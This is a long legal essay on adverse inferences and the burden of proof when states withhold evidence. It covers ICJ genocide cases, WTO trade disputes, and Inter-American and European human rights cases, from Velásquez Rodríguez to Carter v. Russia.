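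In 2007, the court could therefore have correctly inferred from the blacked-out passages that Serbia's leaders knowingly sustained the Bosnian Serb army, but inferring that they ordered the genocide would have gone beyond anything in the unsealed minutes. The complicity finding is the most open to doubt, since better evidence of what the council's members knew might have persuaded some judges, though it would have had to persuade several of the eleven to change the outcome.

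Domestic politics may prevent a state that lost a case for lack of evidence from using evidence that emerges later. The Statute of the International Court of Justice allows a party to seek revision of a judgment within ten years if it discovers a new and decisive fact. In February 2017, days before the deadline, Bosnia's former agent, Sakib Softić, submitted an application. The Court took no action because Bosnia's three-member presidency, which includes a Serb, had not authorised it. Division within the presidency had also nearly ended the original case. In June 1999, the Court recounted, the Serb who then chaired the presidency tried to withdraw the case, and the Court spent more than a year establishing that Bosnia had not agreed.

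### Croatia v. Serbia, 2015

The Court stated its position on the burden of proof more clearly in the next genocide case, which Croatia brought against Serbia over crimes by the Yugoslav army and Serb forces in Croatia, mostly in 1991 and 1992. Croatia argued that Serbia was better placed to explain what had happened in areas those forces controlled at the time. In its judgment of 3 February 2015, the Court refused to reverse the burden, so Serbia did not have to prove that no genocidal acts had taken place. But the Court repeated what it had said in Pulp Mills, that the party without the burden must still co-operate by providing evidence.

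The Court attached no consequence to a breach of that duty to co-operate, so when a respondent keeps its files closed, the judges in each case decide what follows. Croatia also had better access to evidence than Bosnia did. It had recovered the territory by 1998, so its own investigators could open graves and interview witnesses there, and it needed less help from Belgrade to establish what had happened.

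Croatia could not prove intent, and the Court's 2015 judgment set out the test that became central to the Myanmar case. In 2007 the Court had said that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. In 2015 it made explicit that only reasonable alternatives count, so intent to destroy the group must be the only inference that could reasonably be drawn from the acts. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) notes that Bosnia met this standard only for Srebrenica and that Croatia did not meet it at all. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured Croats on a large scale, but it thought their aim could have been to drive the Croats out.

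In its counterclaim over Croatia's offensive of August 1995 against the Serb-held region of Krajina, Serbia relied on the kind of record that Bosnia had been missing. This was a transcript of a meeting on the island of Brioni at which Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, planned the offensive with his generals. The Court found that the transcript did not establish an intent to destroy the Serbs of Krajina. That is a reason not to assume that a leadership's private discussions, once disclosed, will settle the question of intent, though it does not show what was in Belgrade's minutes.

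### The Gambia v. Myanmar, 2026

On 19 November 2026, by nine votes to six, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. It was the first time the Court had found that any state had committed genocide, as Marko Milanovic points out in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The case concerned military "clearance operations" in Rakhine State in 2016 and 2017. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an online guide to the judgment, the Court found that at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and the violence partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages.

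Myanmar took part in the proceedings and defended itself, but it had kept outside investigators away from the scene. It refused entry to the Fact-Finding Mission that the United Nations Human Rights Council set up in 2017, which had to rely largely on interviews with refugees and on satellite images. At the hearings Myanmar then attacked the results. As Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) recounts, its lawyers argued that "no reliance can be placed" on the Mission's findings, because it had asked only for reasonable grounds to believe something and the Court requires fully conclusive evidence. (Alina Miron, the sceptic about such inferences in disputes between states, was among Myanmar's counsel.)

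The Gambia accused Myanmar of destroying evidence as well as keeping investigators out. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026) reports that The Gambia's lawyer, Yasmin El-Amin, told the Court on 27 January 2026 that the junta had deliberately destroyed evidence to hide the scale of the killing. She called the Mission's figure of 10,000 deaths conservative and said some experts' projections were more than double that.

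The Court dealt with the lack of access mainly by scrutinizing how outside investigators had worked and then relying on them. According to the second part of Milanovic's longer analysis, *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the judges thought the Fact-Finding Mission's lower standard called for some caution, but they found its methods rigorous and considered it, on the whole, more credible than similar sources they had used in earlier cases. They also gave considerable weight to a second United Nations body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected evidence with criminal trials in mind. Relying on these bodies denied Myanmar much of the benefit of refusing access. A state that bars investigators should not win by complaining that they never visited, and the judges could reject that complaint without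 guessing what the investigators would have seen.

### Paragraphs 128 to 131

The International Court of Justice also included four paragraphs, 128 to 131, under the heading "Myanmar's non-co-operation". They come at the end of its discussion of how much weight to give different kinds of evidence, after witness statements and United Nations reports. This placement suggests that the judges saw the non-cooperation as something to weigh with the other evidence, but neither the placement nor the heading establishes that they drew an adverse inference.

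The rest of the judgment shows that Myanmar's non-cooperation did not reverse the burden of proof on everything The Gambia alleged. The Gambia had accused Myanmar of four kinds of genocidal act, and the Court found that it had not conclusively proved the fourth, which was imposing measures intended to prevent births. If the non-cooperation had created a general presumption against Myanmar, the lack of conclusive proof would have counted against Myanmar instead of The Gambia. The judges also rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. On the number of deaths, the Court accepted the Mission's estimate as a minimum and did not adopt the higher projections.

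The International Court of Justice also did not include the non-cooperation among the factors from which it inferred genocidal intent. It grouped those factors under four headings: the general context, which included discriminatory laws, hate speech and earlier military operations; the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and people; acts that attacked the foundations of the group, namely sexual violence and the targeting of children; and the system and scale of the operations. All of these are things that Myanmar or its forces did to the Rohingya.

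### Inferring intent from conduct

The Myanmar judgment is easily misread as a victory for adverse inferences, because lawyers also use the word "inference" for finding intent from a pattern of conduct. To find intent that way, a court starts from acts the claimant has proved and asks what purpose would explain them. It draws an adverse inference when a state refuses to provide evidence, by asking why the state would want to keep it back.

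*Genocide, in all the circumstances* (Green, 2026) describes how the first kind worked against Myanmar. The government said its forces had been fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, which had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that the attacks had happened, but it also found that soldiers had systematically shot at fleeing Rohingya, and that the authorities had razed villages and farmland, built security bases and other permanent structures, and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle there. Counter-terrorism does not explain shooting at people who are running away, and in Green's view even a policy of expulsion does not account for everything the Court found.

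Razing a village can support either kind of inference. It destroys evidence of what happened there, so a court could infer that the state had something to hide. The judges instead treated the burning and razing, together with the organised resettlement, as a sign of what Myanmar intended to do to the Rohingya, which did not require them to guess what the lost evidence would have shown.

Six judges were not persuaded. They accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. One of the six, Peter Tomka, had also sat on the Bosnian case, as had Ronny Abraham. In the first part of his analysis on EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic sees some validity in the six judges' complaint that the majority kept the strict test in form but weighed the evidence more flexibly than before. He still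 considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. The Court also clarified that the test does not require genocide to be the perpetrator's only aim, since a government may intend both to defeat insurgents and to destroy a group.

This flexibility would not have saved Bosnia's claim over Srebrenica. The Court had already found genocidal intent there in 2007, but Bosnia lacked proof linking the killers to Belgrade. The Gambia did not need records like the Supreme Defence Council's minutes to prove such a link, because Myanmar's own army carried out the clearance operations. Myanmar also could not withhold much of The Gambia's other evidence, since hundreds of thousands of witnesses were in Bangladesh and the burnt villages were visible in satellite images.

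A refusal of access could hardly meet the "only reasonable inference" test by itself. States turn investigators away for many reasons, including hostility to the United Nations body that sent them and the need to protect real military secrets, and most of those reasons are compatible with crimes short of genocide or with no crime at all. A refusal could reasonably count for more when a state offers an innocent explanation but withholds the records that would support it. Myanmar's army would have had orders and reports from any genuine counter-insurgency campaign. If a respondent withholds such records, a court can give its explanation less weight without presuming that the files contain a plan for genocide.

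## Canada–Aircraft, 1999: trade panels and withheld information

A state that refuses a request for evidence probably breaks no rule at the ICJ, but it does break one at the World Trade Organization (WTO), because of a ruling about loans for small passenger jets. Embraer of Brazil and Bombardier of Canada competed for that market in the 1990s, and each government accused the other of subsidising its own manufacturer. Brazil's complaint against Canada was partly about the Export Development Corporation (EDC), a state lender that financed airlines buying Bombardier aircraft.

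WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports. A loan counts as a subsidy only if it confers a "benefit", meaning better terms than the borrower could get on the market. Brazil therefore had to show what interest the airlines paid, and that figure was in EDC's files.

### What Canada withheld

The most important refusal concerned EDC's financing for Atlantic Southeast Airlines (ASA), a regional carrier in the United States. Brazil got its information about the deal from the annual report of ASA's parent company and its quarterly filing with the American securities regulator. Brazil also quoted Paul Labbé, a former president of EDC, who had said that its financing gave Canadian exporters "an edge" when bidding for business abroad. Canada replied that the edge was its officials' skill in putting together a financing package.

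Brazil asked for the terms of the ASA deal during the consultations that precede a WTO case, and Canada refused. Canada refused again when the panel hearing the case asked for them, arguing that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case and that the panel's safeguards for confidential business information were too weak. According to the panel's report, Canada also refused to give the terms of two loan guarantees, and Brazil complained that Canada had blacked out papers on a separate technology programme so heavily that they were worthless.

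The panel did not draw an adverse inference. It accepted that it might have to draw one when a party withholds evidence that only it possesses, but thought it needed a sufficient basis to do so. Brazil had not tried to show that ASA borrowed at below-market rates. This reasoning is partly circular, since Canada was withholding the rate. Brazil knew that the deal ran for 16.5 years, well over the ten-year limit in an international guideline on export credits, but it relied on this only on appeal, when it was too late to introduce new facts.

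### The Appellate Body's reasoning

Brazil appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which reviewed panels' rulings on points of law. Article 13 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's code of procedure, gives panels the right to seek information and says that a member "should respond promptly and fully" to their requests. In its report, *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999), the Appellate Body read "should" as imposing a legal duty. It reasoned that otherwise a respondent could stop a panel from finding the facts, which would make the complainant's right to a ruling meaningless.

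The Appellate Body then rejected both of Canada's excuses for withholding the information. A panel may need information to judge whether a prima facie case exists, and a party that withholds it because no such case has been made is acting as judge in its own case. Canada had itself proposed the confidentiality safeguards, and the panel had adopted them with one change requested by Brazil. The Appellate Body also found it "curious" that Canada had joined Brazil in asking for the same safeguards on appeal if it thought them inadequate.

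The Appellate Body held that a panel could draw an adverse inference from Canada's refusal to provide information. It reasoned that panels routinely infer facts from other facts, and that a refusal is one of the facts before them. It also relied on an annex to the WTO's subsidies agreement that provides for adverse inferences in disputes about subsidies that are unlawful only if they cause harm. Panels could hardly have less power, it reasoned, in disputes about subsidies that the agreement bans outright. The Appellate Body treated inferences as separate from the burden of proof, so a panel may draw one before the claimant has made a prima facie case. However, the facts must rationally support the inference, and a panel may not draw it as a punishment.

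The Appellate Body cited, among other authorities, the passage in Corfu Channel about a more liberal recourse to inferences. This was an odd choice, since the ICJ had drawn no inference from Britain's refusal in that case. The Appellate Body had a closer precedent in Judge Philip Jessup's separate opinion in Barcelona Traction (1970). Jessup wrote that when a party fails to produce a relevant document in its possession, a court may infer that the document would have exposed unfavourable facts.

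Canada's refusal met nearly all the conditions that commercial arbitrators set. There was no reason to doubt that the information existed and was relevant, Canada had not denied having it, the public could not get it, and both of Canada's excuses had failed. The WTO's appeal judges said that if they had been deciding the case, they "might well have concluded" that the ASA papers included information prejudicial to Canada's denial. They also found the panel's explanation unclear about whether it had ignored the refusal or had weighed it with everything else and found the total insufficient. They suggested that panels should in future warn parties that a refusal may lead to inferences.

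They nevertheless left the panel's decision alone. The panel had discretion over whether to draw the inference, and the record did not show that it had abused that discretion. The claim about EDC's loans stayed "not proven", and Brazil was free to bring another. Canada therefore won the point despite having broken a duty without a valid excuse. An appeal body confined to questions of law has good reason not to reweigh evidence, but such wide discretion makes it hard for a government to predict the consequences of a refusal. The Appellate Body was somewhat firmer in a later ruling on American limits on wheat gluten imports, where, according to the WTO's index of its case law, it called a refusal "an important fact" in deciding what to infer.

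### Canada's objection

Canada had won on EDC's lending but objected to the reasoning before the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), the meeting of all members that adopts reports. In its *Canadian Statement to the DSB, August 20, 1999* (1999), the Government of Canada argued that the negotiators had presumably meant something weaker by "should" in Article 13, since the other three sentences of the same paragraph use "shall", and that the right to "seek" information was only a right to ask. It also argued that, by requiring members to answer even when no prima facie case had been made, the Appellate Body had invited them to file unsubstantiated complaints and let the panel investigate for them. It predicted an exponential rise in the number of cases.

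Canada's argument about wording is good, and the treaty contains better support for it than Canada cited. An appendix on expert groups says members "shall respond promptly and fully" to the experts' requests, so the drafters knew how to write a plain obligation. But Canada's reading implies that members owe more to an advisory group of experts than to the panel deciding the case, which is hard to believe.

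The concern about fishing expeditions was easier to answer. The Appellate Body had already held, in a dispute over Japanese import rules for farm products, that a panel may not use its powers to make a complainant's case for it. In a later case about American cotton subsidies, the panel demanded payment data from the United States only after Brazil had explained exactly how it would use them. Panels can also err by asking for too little information. According to the WTO's index, the Appellate Body faulted a panel in a dispute over American support for large civil aircraft because it refused to seek information that the complainant needed for a prima facie case.

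### What the second case brought out

Brazil brought its new complaint in January 2001. In a letter annexed to the WTO report, it first asked the panel to obtain documents on all official support for Bombardier's regional jet sales since 1995. The panel thought this too broad because, in its words, it was "not a commission of enquiry", but it did make specific requests to Canada where Brazil had offered particular information or arguments.

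This time Canada was more open. In June 2001 it supplied the terms of a financing offer it had made the month before to another American carrier, Air Wisconsin. The panel had almost no special procedures for business secrets, and Canada said it wanted none, which makes its 1999 plea look weak. The Appellate Body's ruling may have made Canada more careful, but Canada also had another reason to disclose these terms, because its defence was that it had merely matched a Brazilian offer.

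The public version of the WTO panel report *Canada – Export Credits and Loan Guarantees for Regional Aircraft* (2002) has empty brackets in place of the interest rates, but readers can still follow much of the panel's reasoning. One of the deals was EDC's March 1997 offer to ASA. This was almost certainly the transaction from the first case, since EDC had no other financing with ASA in place a year later.

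The interest rate on that offer was evidence against Canada, and without contrary evidence the panel would have found that it conferred a benefit. Canada then produced market comparisons. ASA's rate looked low compared with the rate on one airline's aircraft-backed securities, but not compared with the rate on a large American airline's ordinary bonds. The panel called the evidence "credible but conflicting", and Brazil lost on this loan because it had the burden of proof.

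The inference that the Appellate Body had hinted at was correct, since the withheld terms did include information prejudicial to Canada's denial. But a 1999 finding that the ASA loan was a subsidy would have gone further than the later evidence did. Even that evidence was incomplete. Brazil pointed out that Canada had supplied no internal pricing memos for ASA, and the panel let Canada rely on comparisons it might have chosen years later.

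The panel did find that three of EDC's other loans, made to the American airline Comair in July 1996, August 1997 and February 1999, were prohibited export subsidies. All three predated the first panel's report of April 1999, which found no prima facie case against EDC's lending. For the July 1996 loan, the evidence against EDC included a memo from its own files listing market rates for Comair. The panel also ruled against financing for Air Wisconsin and the Spanish airline Air Nostrum under the Canada Account, a fund that EDC ran on the government's behalf. It rejected Brazil's claims about the rest of the loans.

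In the first case, Brazil wanted the panel to infer that EDC's lending to the regional aircraft sector conferred a benefit. That inference would have been right about some of the loans and unproven for most. Evidence about individual loans eventually distinguished the two groups, and no inference from a refusal could have supplied that evidence. In 2003, arbitrators set the trade countermeasures available to Brazil at US$247,797,000, according to *Dispute Settlement DS222*, antidumping.vn's repost of the WTO's case summary.

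Brazil also asked the second WTO panel for an adverse inference. Canada had been late in producing a document about a deal by Investissement Québec, a provincial agency, and Brazil wanted the panel to presume that Canada was hiding others. The panel declined, although it wrote that "one might have hoped" for more openness from Canada. Its questions had covered only the agency's equity guarantees, and the undisclosed support was of another kind, so Canada had answered what the panel asked. The panel also accepted Canada's assurance that, to the best of its knowledge, it had handed everything over.

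### Annex V

Annex V of the subsidies agreement, which the Appellate Body relied on, leaves panels less freedom. It applies when one member claims that another's subsidy, though not banned outright, is causing "serious prejudice" to its interests, for example by taking sales from its companies. The Dispute Settlement Body nominates a representative to help gather evidence early in the case, and every member must co-operate.

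If the subsidising government does not cooperate, the complainant may argue from whatever evidence it has, including the non-cooperation itself. The panel may fill the gaps with the best information otherwise available, and it "should draw adverse inferences". Before doing either, it must consider the representative's advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to meet them. The panel ordinarily should not later ask an uncooperative party for missing information that would help its own case.

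If "should" imposes a duty on governments in Article 13, it presumably also limits panels' discretion under Annex V. The main difficulty has been starting the Annex V procedure. In the dispute over American support for large civil aircraft, the two sides could not agree to start it, and the panel declined to use its own power to request information instead. The Appellate Body held in 2012 that the procedure starts automatically once a complainant requests it and the case goes to a panel.

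### Facts available

Governments meet refusals far more often in their own trade investigations than in disputes at the WTO. When an industry complains that imports are subsidised, or that foreign firms are "dumping" them by selling them for less than they charge at home, the importing country's trade authority investigates and may impose extra duties. It sends long questionnaires to foreign companies and governments and may visit them to check the answers, but it cannot force anyone abroad to reply.

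Article 12.7 of the WTO's subsidies agreement lets the investigating authority decide on the facts available when a firm or government refuses access, fails to supply necessary information within a reasonable time or significantly impedes the investigation. The anti-dumping agreement has a matching rule, with an annex on how to apply it. Under the annex, authorities should treat second-hand information with "special circumspection", but a party that withholds evidence may get a worse result than if it had co-operated.

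If an exporter will not disclose the rate on a loan from a state bank, the investigating authority might use the rate that another company in the same industry paid to the same bank, as a reasonable estimate. It could also pick the most generous loan it has ever found in that country, reasoning that the exporter must not profit from silence. American law permits "adverse facts available" of this kind against a party that has not co-operated to the best of its ability. In disputes over Mexican duties on rice and American duties on Indian steel, the Appellate Body held that the WTO rule on using available facts is meant to replace missing information, not to punish.

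Unlike a WTO panel, the authority also has a stake in the outcome. It writes the questionnaire, judges whether the answers are good enough and chooses the substitute facts, all on behalf of the government whose industry asked for the duties.

### The supercalendered paper dispute

In 2015, the United States Department of Commerce imposed duties on Canadian producers of supercalendered paper, the glossy kind used for catalogues and advertising inserts. Its questionnaires included a catch-all question about any other government assistance. According to Sohlberg's note *United States* (*World Trade Review*, 2020), officials later discovered a programme that a company had not reported. The department applied adverse facts available and found that the programme was a subsidy it could offset with duties. Canada requested consultations in March 2016 (antidumping.vn, *Dispute Settlement DS505*, 2022)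 and challenged both the general practice and the duties on paper.

To impose such a duty, an authority must establish that the government made a financial contribution, that the contribution conferred a benefit, and that it was specific to certain companies or industries. An unreported payment in a mill's accounts can show a contribution. The department inferred benefit and specificity from the fact that the mill had not mentioned the payment. But a mill that sold electricity to a province at the going rate might leave the payment out because it did not regard a sale as assistance. In that case the omission is poor evidence of a subsidy, and treating it as proof penalizes the mill for an incomplete answer.

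Under the treaty, an authority may replace missing information only if that information was necessary, and an incomplete answer to a catch-all question does not establish that it was. The WTO panel ruled against the department's practice in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the finding in *United States – Countervailing Measures on Supercalendered Paper from Canada* (2020). The department did have a reason to be severe, since a company that faces no penalty for omissions has every reason to report only what the investigators are sure to find.

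By then the dispute was mostly about the future. The United States Trade Representative's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022) objected that Canada wanted countermeasures against a practice that no longer affected any Canadian goods. The arbitrator gave Canada a formula instead of a sum. According to *WTO circulates arbitration decision in US-Canada paper dispute*, from the customs brokers' association CSCB, Canada may use an economic model to calculate its retaliation if the United States applies the practice to Canadian goods again.

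### When a state pleads security

Canada's 1999 plea of commercial secrecy had less support in the treaties than a plea of national security would have had. Under Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that became part of WTO law, nothing in the agreement requires a member to furnish information "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". The words "it considers" leave the judgment largely to the member. Article XXI(b), which excuses trade restrictions, uses the same words but, unlike Article XXI(a), adds a list of circumstances, such as arms traffic and war "or other emergency in international relations".

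Governments have relied on this paragraph since the GATT's early days. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and the United States cited the paragraph when it declined to name the goods it considered most strategic. The other GATT members rejected the complaint by a large majority.

It is debatable whether Article XXI(a) overrides the duty in Article 13, since that duty comes from a different agreement. If it does, the refusal is lawful and a panel cannot treat it as a breach. A panel could still in principle draw an adverse inference from a lawful refusal, because the Appellate Body described an inference in 1999 as a conclusion from the facts and not a penalty. But the failure of Canada's excuses was part of the case for an inference, and a genuine security plea supplies the innocent explanation that Canada lacked. If panels routinely ruled against members who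 invoked Article XXI(a), the right to withhold information would protect them very little.

The panels that have ruled on security since 2019 dealt mainly with paragraph (b) and its equivalents, under which the member has to justify a restriction. In the first of these cases, Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia would not describe the emergency in any detail and only alluded to events since 2014. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and that a member must explain its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the member must explain. Because the conflict with Ukraine was widely known, the panel found Russia's allusions "minimally satisfactory" and ruled in its favour.

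Saudi Arabia went further in a 2020 case, saying that its security interests prevented it from engaging with Qatar at all. Qatar had accused it of failing to act against beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster of sports channels. The panel still required Qatar to make a prima facie case, and found that it had. It accepted the security defence for measures that had kept the Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but rejected it for the failure to prosecute the pirates, because it found no plausible connection between that failure and the security interests Saudi Arabia had named.

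In 2022, panels also ruled against American duties on steel and aluminium. The United States had argued that it alone could judge its invocation of security, but the panels examined the record and found no sufficiently grave emergency. The United States then appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, and this stopped the reports from taking effect.

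None of these panels needed an adverse inference to rule against a member that had explained too little, because that member was relying on the exception. Article XXI(a) would be harder to apply where the complainant has the burden of proof and the secret papers are the only evidence, as in a claim that a defence ministry's contracts subsidise a civilian aircraft maker. A panel might then ask an independent expert to read the contracts in private. If the government also refused that, the panel could leave the burden with the complainant and still decline to rely on the government's summary of the contracts.

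## Human rights and criminal courts: disappearances and classified files

Human rights courts have gone further than the ICJ or WTO panels against states that withhold evidence. They routinely draw inferences from the refusal, and in some cases they also shift the burden of proof to the state. They do this because the family of someone taken by soldiers may have only a few frightened witnesses, while the accused state controls the prisoner, the file and the place where it happened. A government bringing a WTO complaint, by contrast, has diplomats, market data and company filings to draw on.

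### A disappearance in Honduras

On 12 September 1981, seven armed men in civilian clothes seized a student, Manfredo Velásquez, in a car park in Tegucigalpa, Honduras. They used a car without number plates. His family asked the courts three times to make the authorities produce him and filed two criminal complaints, without result. In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided his case, Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras, which was one of its first.

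Honduras denied that its forces had taken Velásquez. It tried to discredit the witnesses as criminals or enemies of the state, but it submitted no documents on the merits and did not plead secrecy. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, bore the burden of proof. It proposed to prove first that Honduran officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and then to link Velásquez to that practice. The judges accepted this method because people who make others disappear also try to destroy the evidence.

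The evidence for a practice of disappearances was strong. The Court found that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared from 1981 to 1984. Typically, armed men watched the victims for some time, then seized them using cars with tinted windows and false plates or none. Florencio Caballero, a former soldier, described the work of Battalion 316, which he said had carried out the kidnappings. The evidence about Velásquez was thinner. Caballero had heard about Velásquez's kidnapping only from a lieutenant. Another witness said that as a prisoner he had heard a man in the next room give his name as Manfredo Velásquez and ask for help.

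Velásquez's disappearance fit the wider practice, which made up for much of this weakness. He was politically active, the kidnappers used the usual methods, and the authorities issued the usual denials. Those denials carried little weight because officials had also denied holding people who later reappeared in their custody.

In Velásquez Rodríguez, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot rely in its defence on a lack of evidence that nobody could obtain without its help. It added that the way Honduras conducted its defence would have been enough to prove many of the allegations, since a court may treat silence or evasive answers as an admission unless the record indicates otherwise. The judges also admitted late evidence, ordered more and summoned officers to testify, rather than relying on silence alone. The case therefore gives stronger support for adding a state's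 silence to a proven pattern than for finding a state responsible on silence alone. In 1993 Honduras's own human rights commissioner, Leo Valladares, confirmed the pattern in a report that listed more than 170 disappearances.

### The report that Turkey would not show

The outcome of *Timurtaş v. Turkey*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2000, depended largely on one photocopy. Mehmet Timurtaş said that gendarmes, the soldiers who police rural Turkey, had seized his son Abdulvahap near a village in the south-east on 14 August 1993, during the war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Turkey denied this and produced registers from four detention centres, none of which listed Abdulvahap. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time investigated complaints before they reached the Court, found so many anomalies in the registers that it refused to rely on them.

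No eyewitness to the arrest testified. But the father's lawyers had a photocopy of a military report that recorded it, apparently signed by the local commander. The commander told investigators that his men had not arrested Abdulvahap, but admitted that the signature looked like his.

Turkey said the photocopy could be a forgery. To show how easy forgery was, its representative gave the judges copies he had altered on a computer, including one with his own name in place of that of a Syrian arrested with Abdulvahap. Turkey said the genuine report with that reference number was a different document, which it could not produce because the report contained military secrets.

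The judges replied that the Commission's investigators, none of whom was Turkish, could have compared the two documents without reading their contents. They drew an inference from Turkey's failure to allow this, also considered the signature and the standard format, and accepted the photocopy as authentic.

The inference was sound because it concerned one narrow fact and other evidence supported it. Turkey could also have settled the question with almost no risk to its secrets. Refusing a comparison made much more sense if the document under that number matched the photocopy than if it was different.

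It still proved only that gendarmes had detained Abdulvahap. To decide whether he had died, the European Court of Human Rights relied on a state's duty to account for anyone it detains. The security forces had wanted him as a PKK suspect, and there had been no news of him for six and a half years. The Commission had thought his death highly probable but not proven, but the Court presumed that he had died in custody and held Turkey responsible.

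### When the burden moves

*Akkum and Others v. Turkey* (2005) concerned three men found dead after a military operation in the same region on 10 November 1992. The ears of one, Mehmet Akkum, had been cut off. Turkey withheld the operation plan and the final report, which a colonel had described as a precise account of the whole operation. The Commission asked for the report twice in 1997 and invited Turkey to explain in writing if national security prevented disclosure. Turkey did not answer, so the judges had no claim of secrecy to assess.

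The European Court of Human Rights treated the deaths in two ways. For one of the men, Derviş Karakoç, the women who were the last civilians to see him alive gave consistent testimony, while officers gave contradictory or untruthful testimony. The Court inferred that soldiers had shot him, as his mother alleged. The only witness for Akkum and Mehmet Akan was a woman with poor eyesight who had seen them held by soldiers. The final report would have identified the units in that area. Without it, neither the families nor the Commission could call soldiers from those units, and none of the gendarmes Turkey offered as witnesses had served in the area.

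The judges therefore shifted the burden of proof for those two deaths to Turkey. It had to show conclusively that the withheld papers could not support the families' claims, or explain convincingly how the men had died. Turkey said they had died in crossfire with the PKK. But no soldier was hurt in what Turkey called a large battle, and nobody found a militant's body. The Court held that Turkey had failed to account for the deaths and was liable for them.

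The rule came from cases about prisoners. If someone enters a police station healthy and leaves it injured, the police must explain the injury, because only they know what happened. The European Court of Human Rights extended this to people found dead in an area under the state's exclusive control, where the missing documents prevented the judges from establishing the facts. The applicant's account must still be consistent. According to EHRAC's *Koku v. Turkey*, a case summary from a group of human rights lawyers, the Court could not shift the burden in that disappearance case because the applicant had given contradictory versions of events.

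Turkey had also broken Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to provide "all necessary facilities" for the Court's examination of a case. A state can breach this article even if the underlying complaint fails.

### A classified decision about Katyn

*Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013) concerned the investigation into the Katyn massacre of 1940, when the Soviet secret police shot thousands of Polish prisoners of war at Katyn and other places. Military prosecutors in Moscow closed the investigation in September 2004 with a decision that Russia classified as top secret. Relatives of the victims complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which asked Russia for a copy of the decision. Russia refused, saying that the decision contained intelligence information and that Russian law forbade sending classified material to international organisations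 that could not guarantee confidentiality.

The European Court of Human Rights admitted that it was not well equipped to challenge a government's judgment about national security. It asked instead whether any independent body had tested that judgment, and found that none had. The Russian courts had checked that the proper officials had classified the decision, but not whether releasing it more than seventy years after the killings would do any harm. Russia knew it could ask the Court to restrict access to the document or hold a closed hearing, but never did. It also could not use its own secrecy law to excuse its failure to meet a treaty obligation.

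In earlier cases the Court had developed other ways to test a claim of secrecy without reading the secret material. If the concern is legitimate, the government should be able to black out the sensitive passages or supply a summary. The Court is also sceptical when outsiders, such as a lawyer in a civil suit, have already read the document. In cases about disappearances in Chechnya, Russia claimed that its law barred the release of files on open investigations. The judges noted that the law regulated such releases but did not prohibit them, and that Russia had given the Court similar files in other cases without objecting.

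In the Katyn case, the judges unanimously found that Russia had breached Article 38. But a majority held that they had no power to examine the investigation into the killings, which took place 58 years before the Convention bound Russia, and that Russia's treatment of the relatives had not been inhuman. The relatives got no compensation, because the breach of Article 38 was procedural, and they did not receive the document. An inference about who shot the victims would not have helped them, since Moscow had admitted in 1990 that the Soviet secret police were responsible.

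### The Litvinenko killing

In *Carter v. Russia* (2021) the refusal did affect the main question. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006. A British public inquiry concluded that two Russians, Andrei Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, had poisoned him. His widow had to show that they had acted for the Russian state. According to Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the Court's case law, Russia refused to hand over its investigation files because the investigation was still open and its domestic rules did not allow disclosure.

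Litvinenko died in a place Russia did not control, and Britain had the body, the hotel and the forensic evidence. But any evidence of who had sent Lugovoy and Kovtun was in Russia, which had also refused to extradite them. The judges therefore shifted the burden of proof only on the question of who had sent them. Russia had to investigate whether any state body had directed the killing, and it had not done so. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *The long reach of the ECHR*, the Court drew adverse inferences from Russia's refusal to disclose any documents and found that Russia had not displaced the prima facie evidence against it. Irish Legal News' *ECtHR* gives the votes as unanimous on Article 38 and six to one on responsibility for the killing.

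Carter extends the reasoning in Akkum considerably. In Akkum, the state controlled the area where the men died, while in Carter it controlled only the information about its own role. Many disputes between governments resemble Carter in this respect. However, the judges in Carter already had substantial evidence, since the inquiry had identified the poisoners.

### Russia stays away

On 9 July 2025 the same court decided a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands had brought against Russia. The case covered abuses in occupied parts of Ukraine and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. Russia had rejected the Court's jurisdiction since the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, expelled it in 2022. It took no part in the merits phase for that reason, not on grounds of secrecy.

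The Global Legal Post's *European Court of Human Rights holds Russia accountable for human rights violations* reports that the Court held Russia's refusal to participate and co-operate to be itself a breach of the Convention. The Court's rules also allow it to draw inferences when a party fails to take part effectively, and a state cannot stop a case by staying away. The Court found Russia responsible for the abuses and for the downing of flight MH17.

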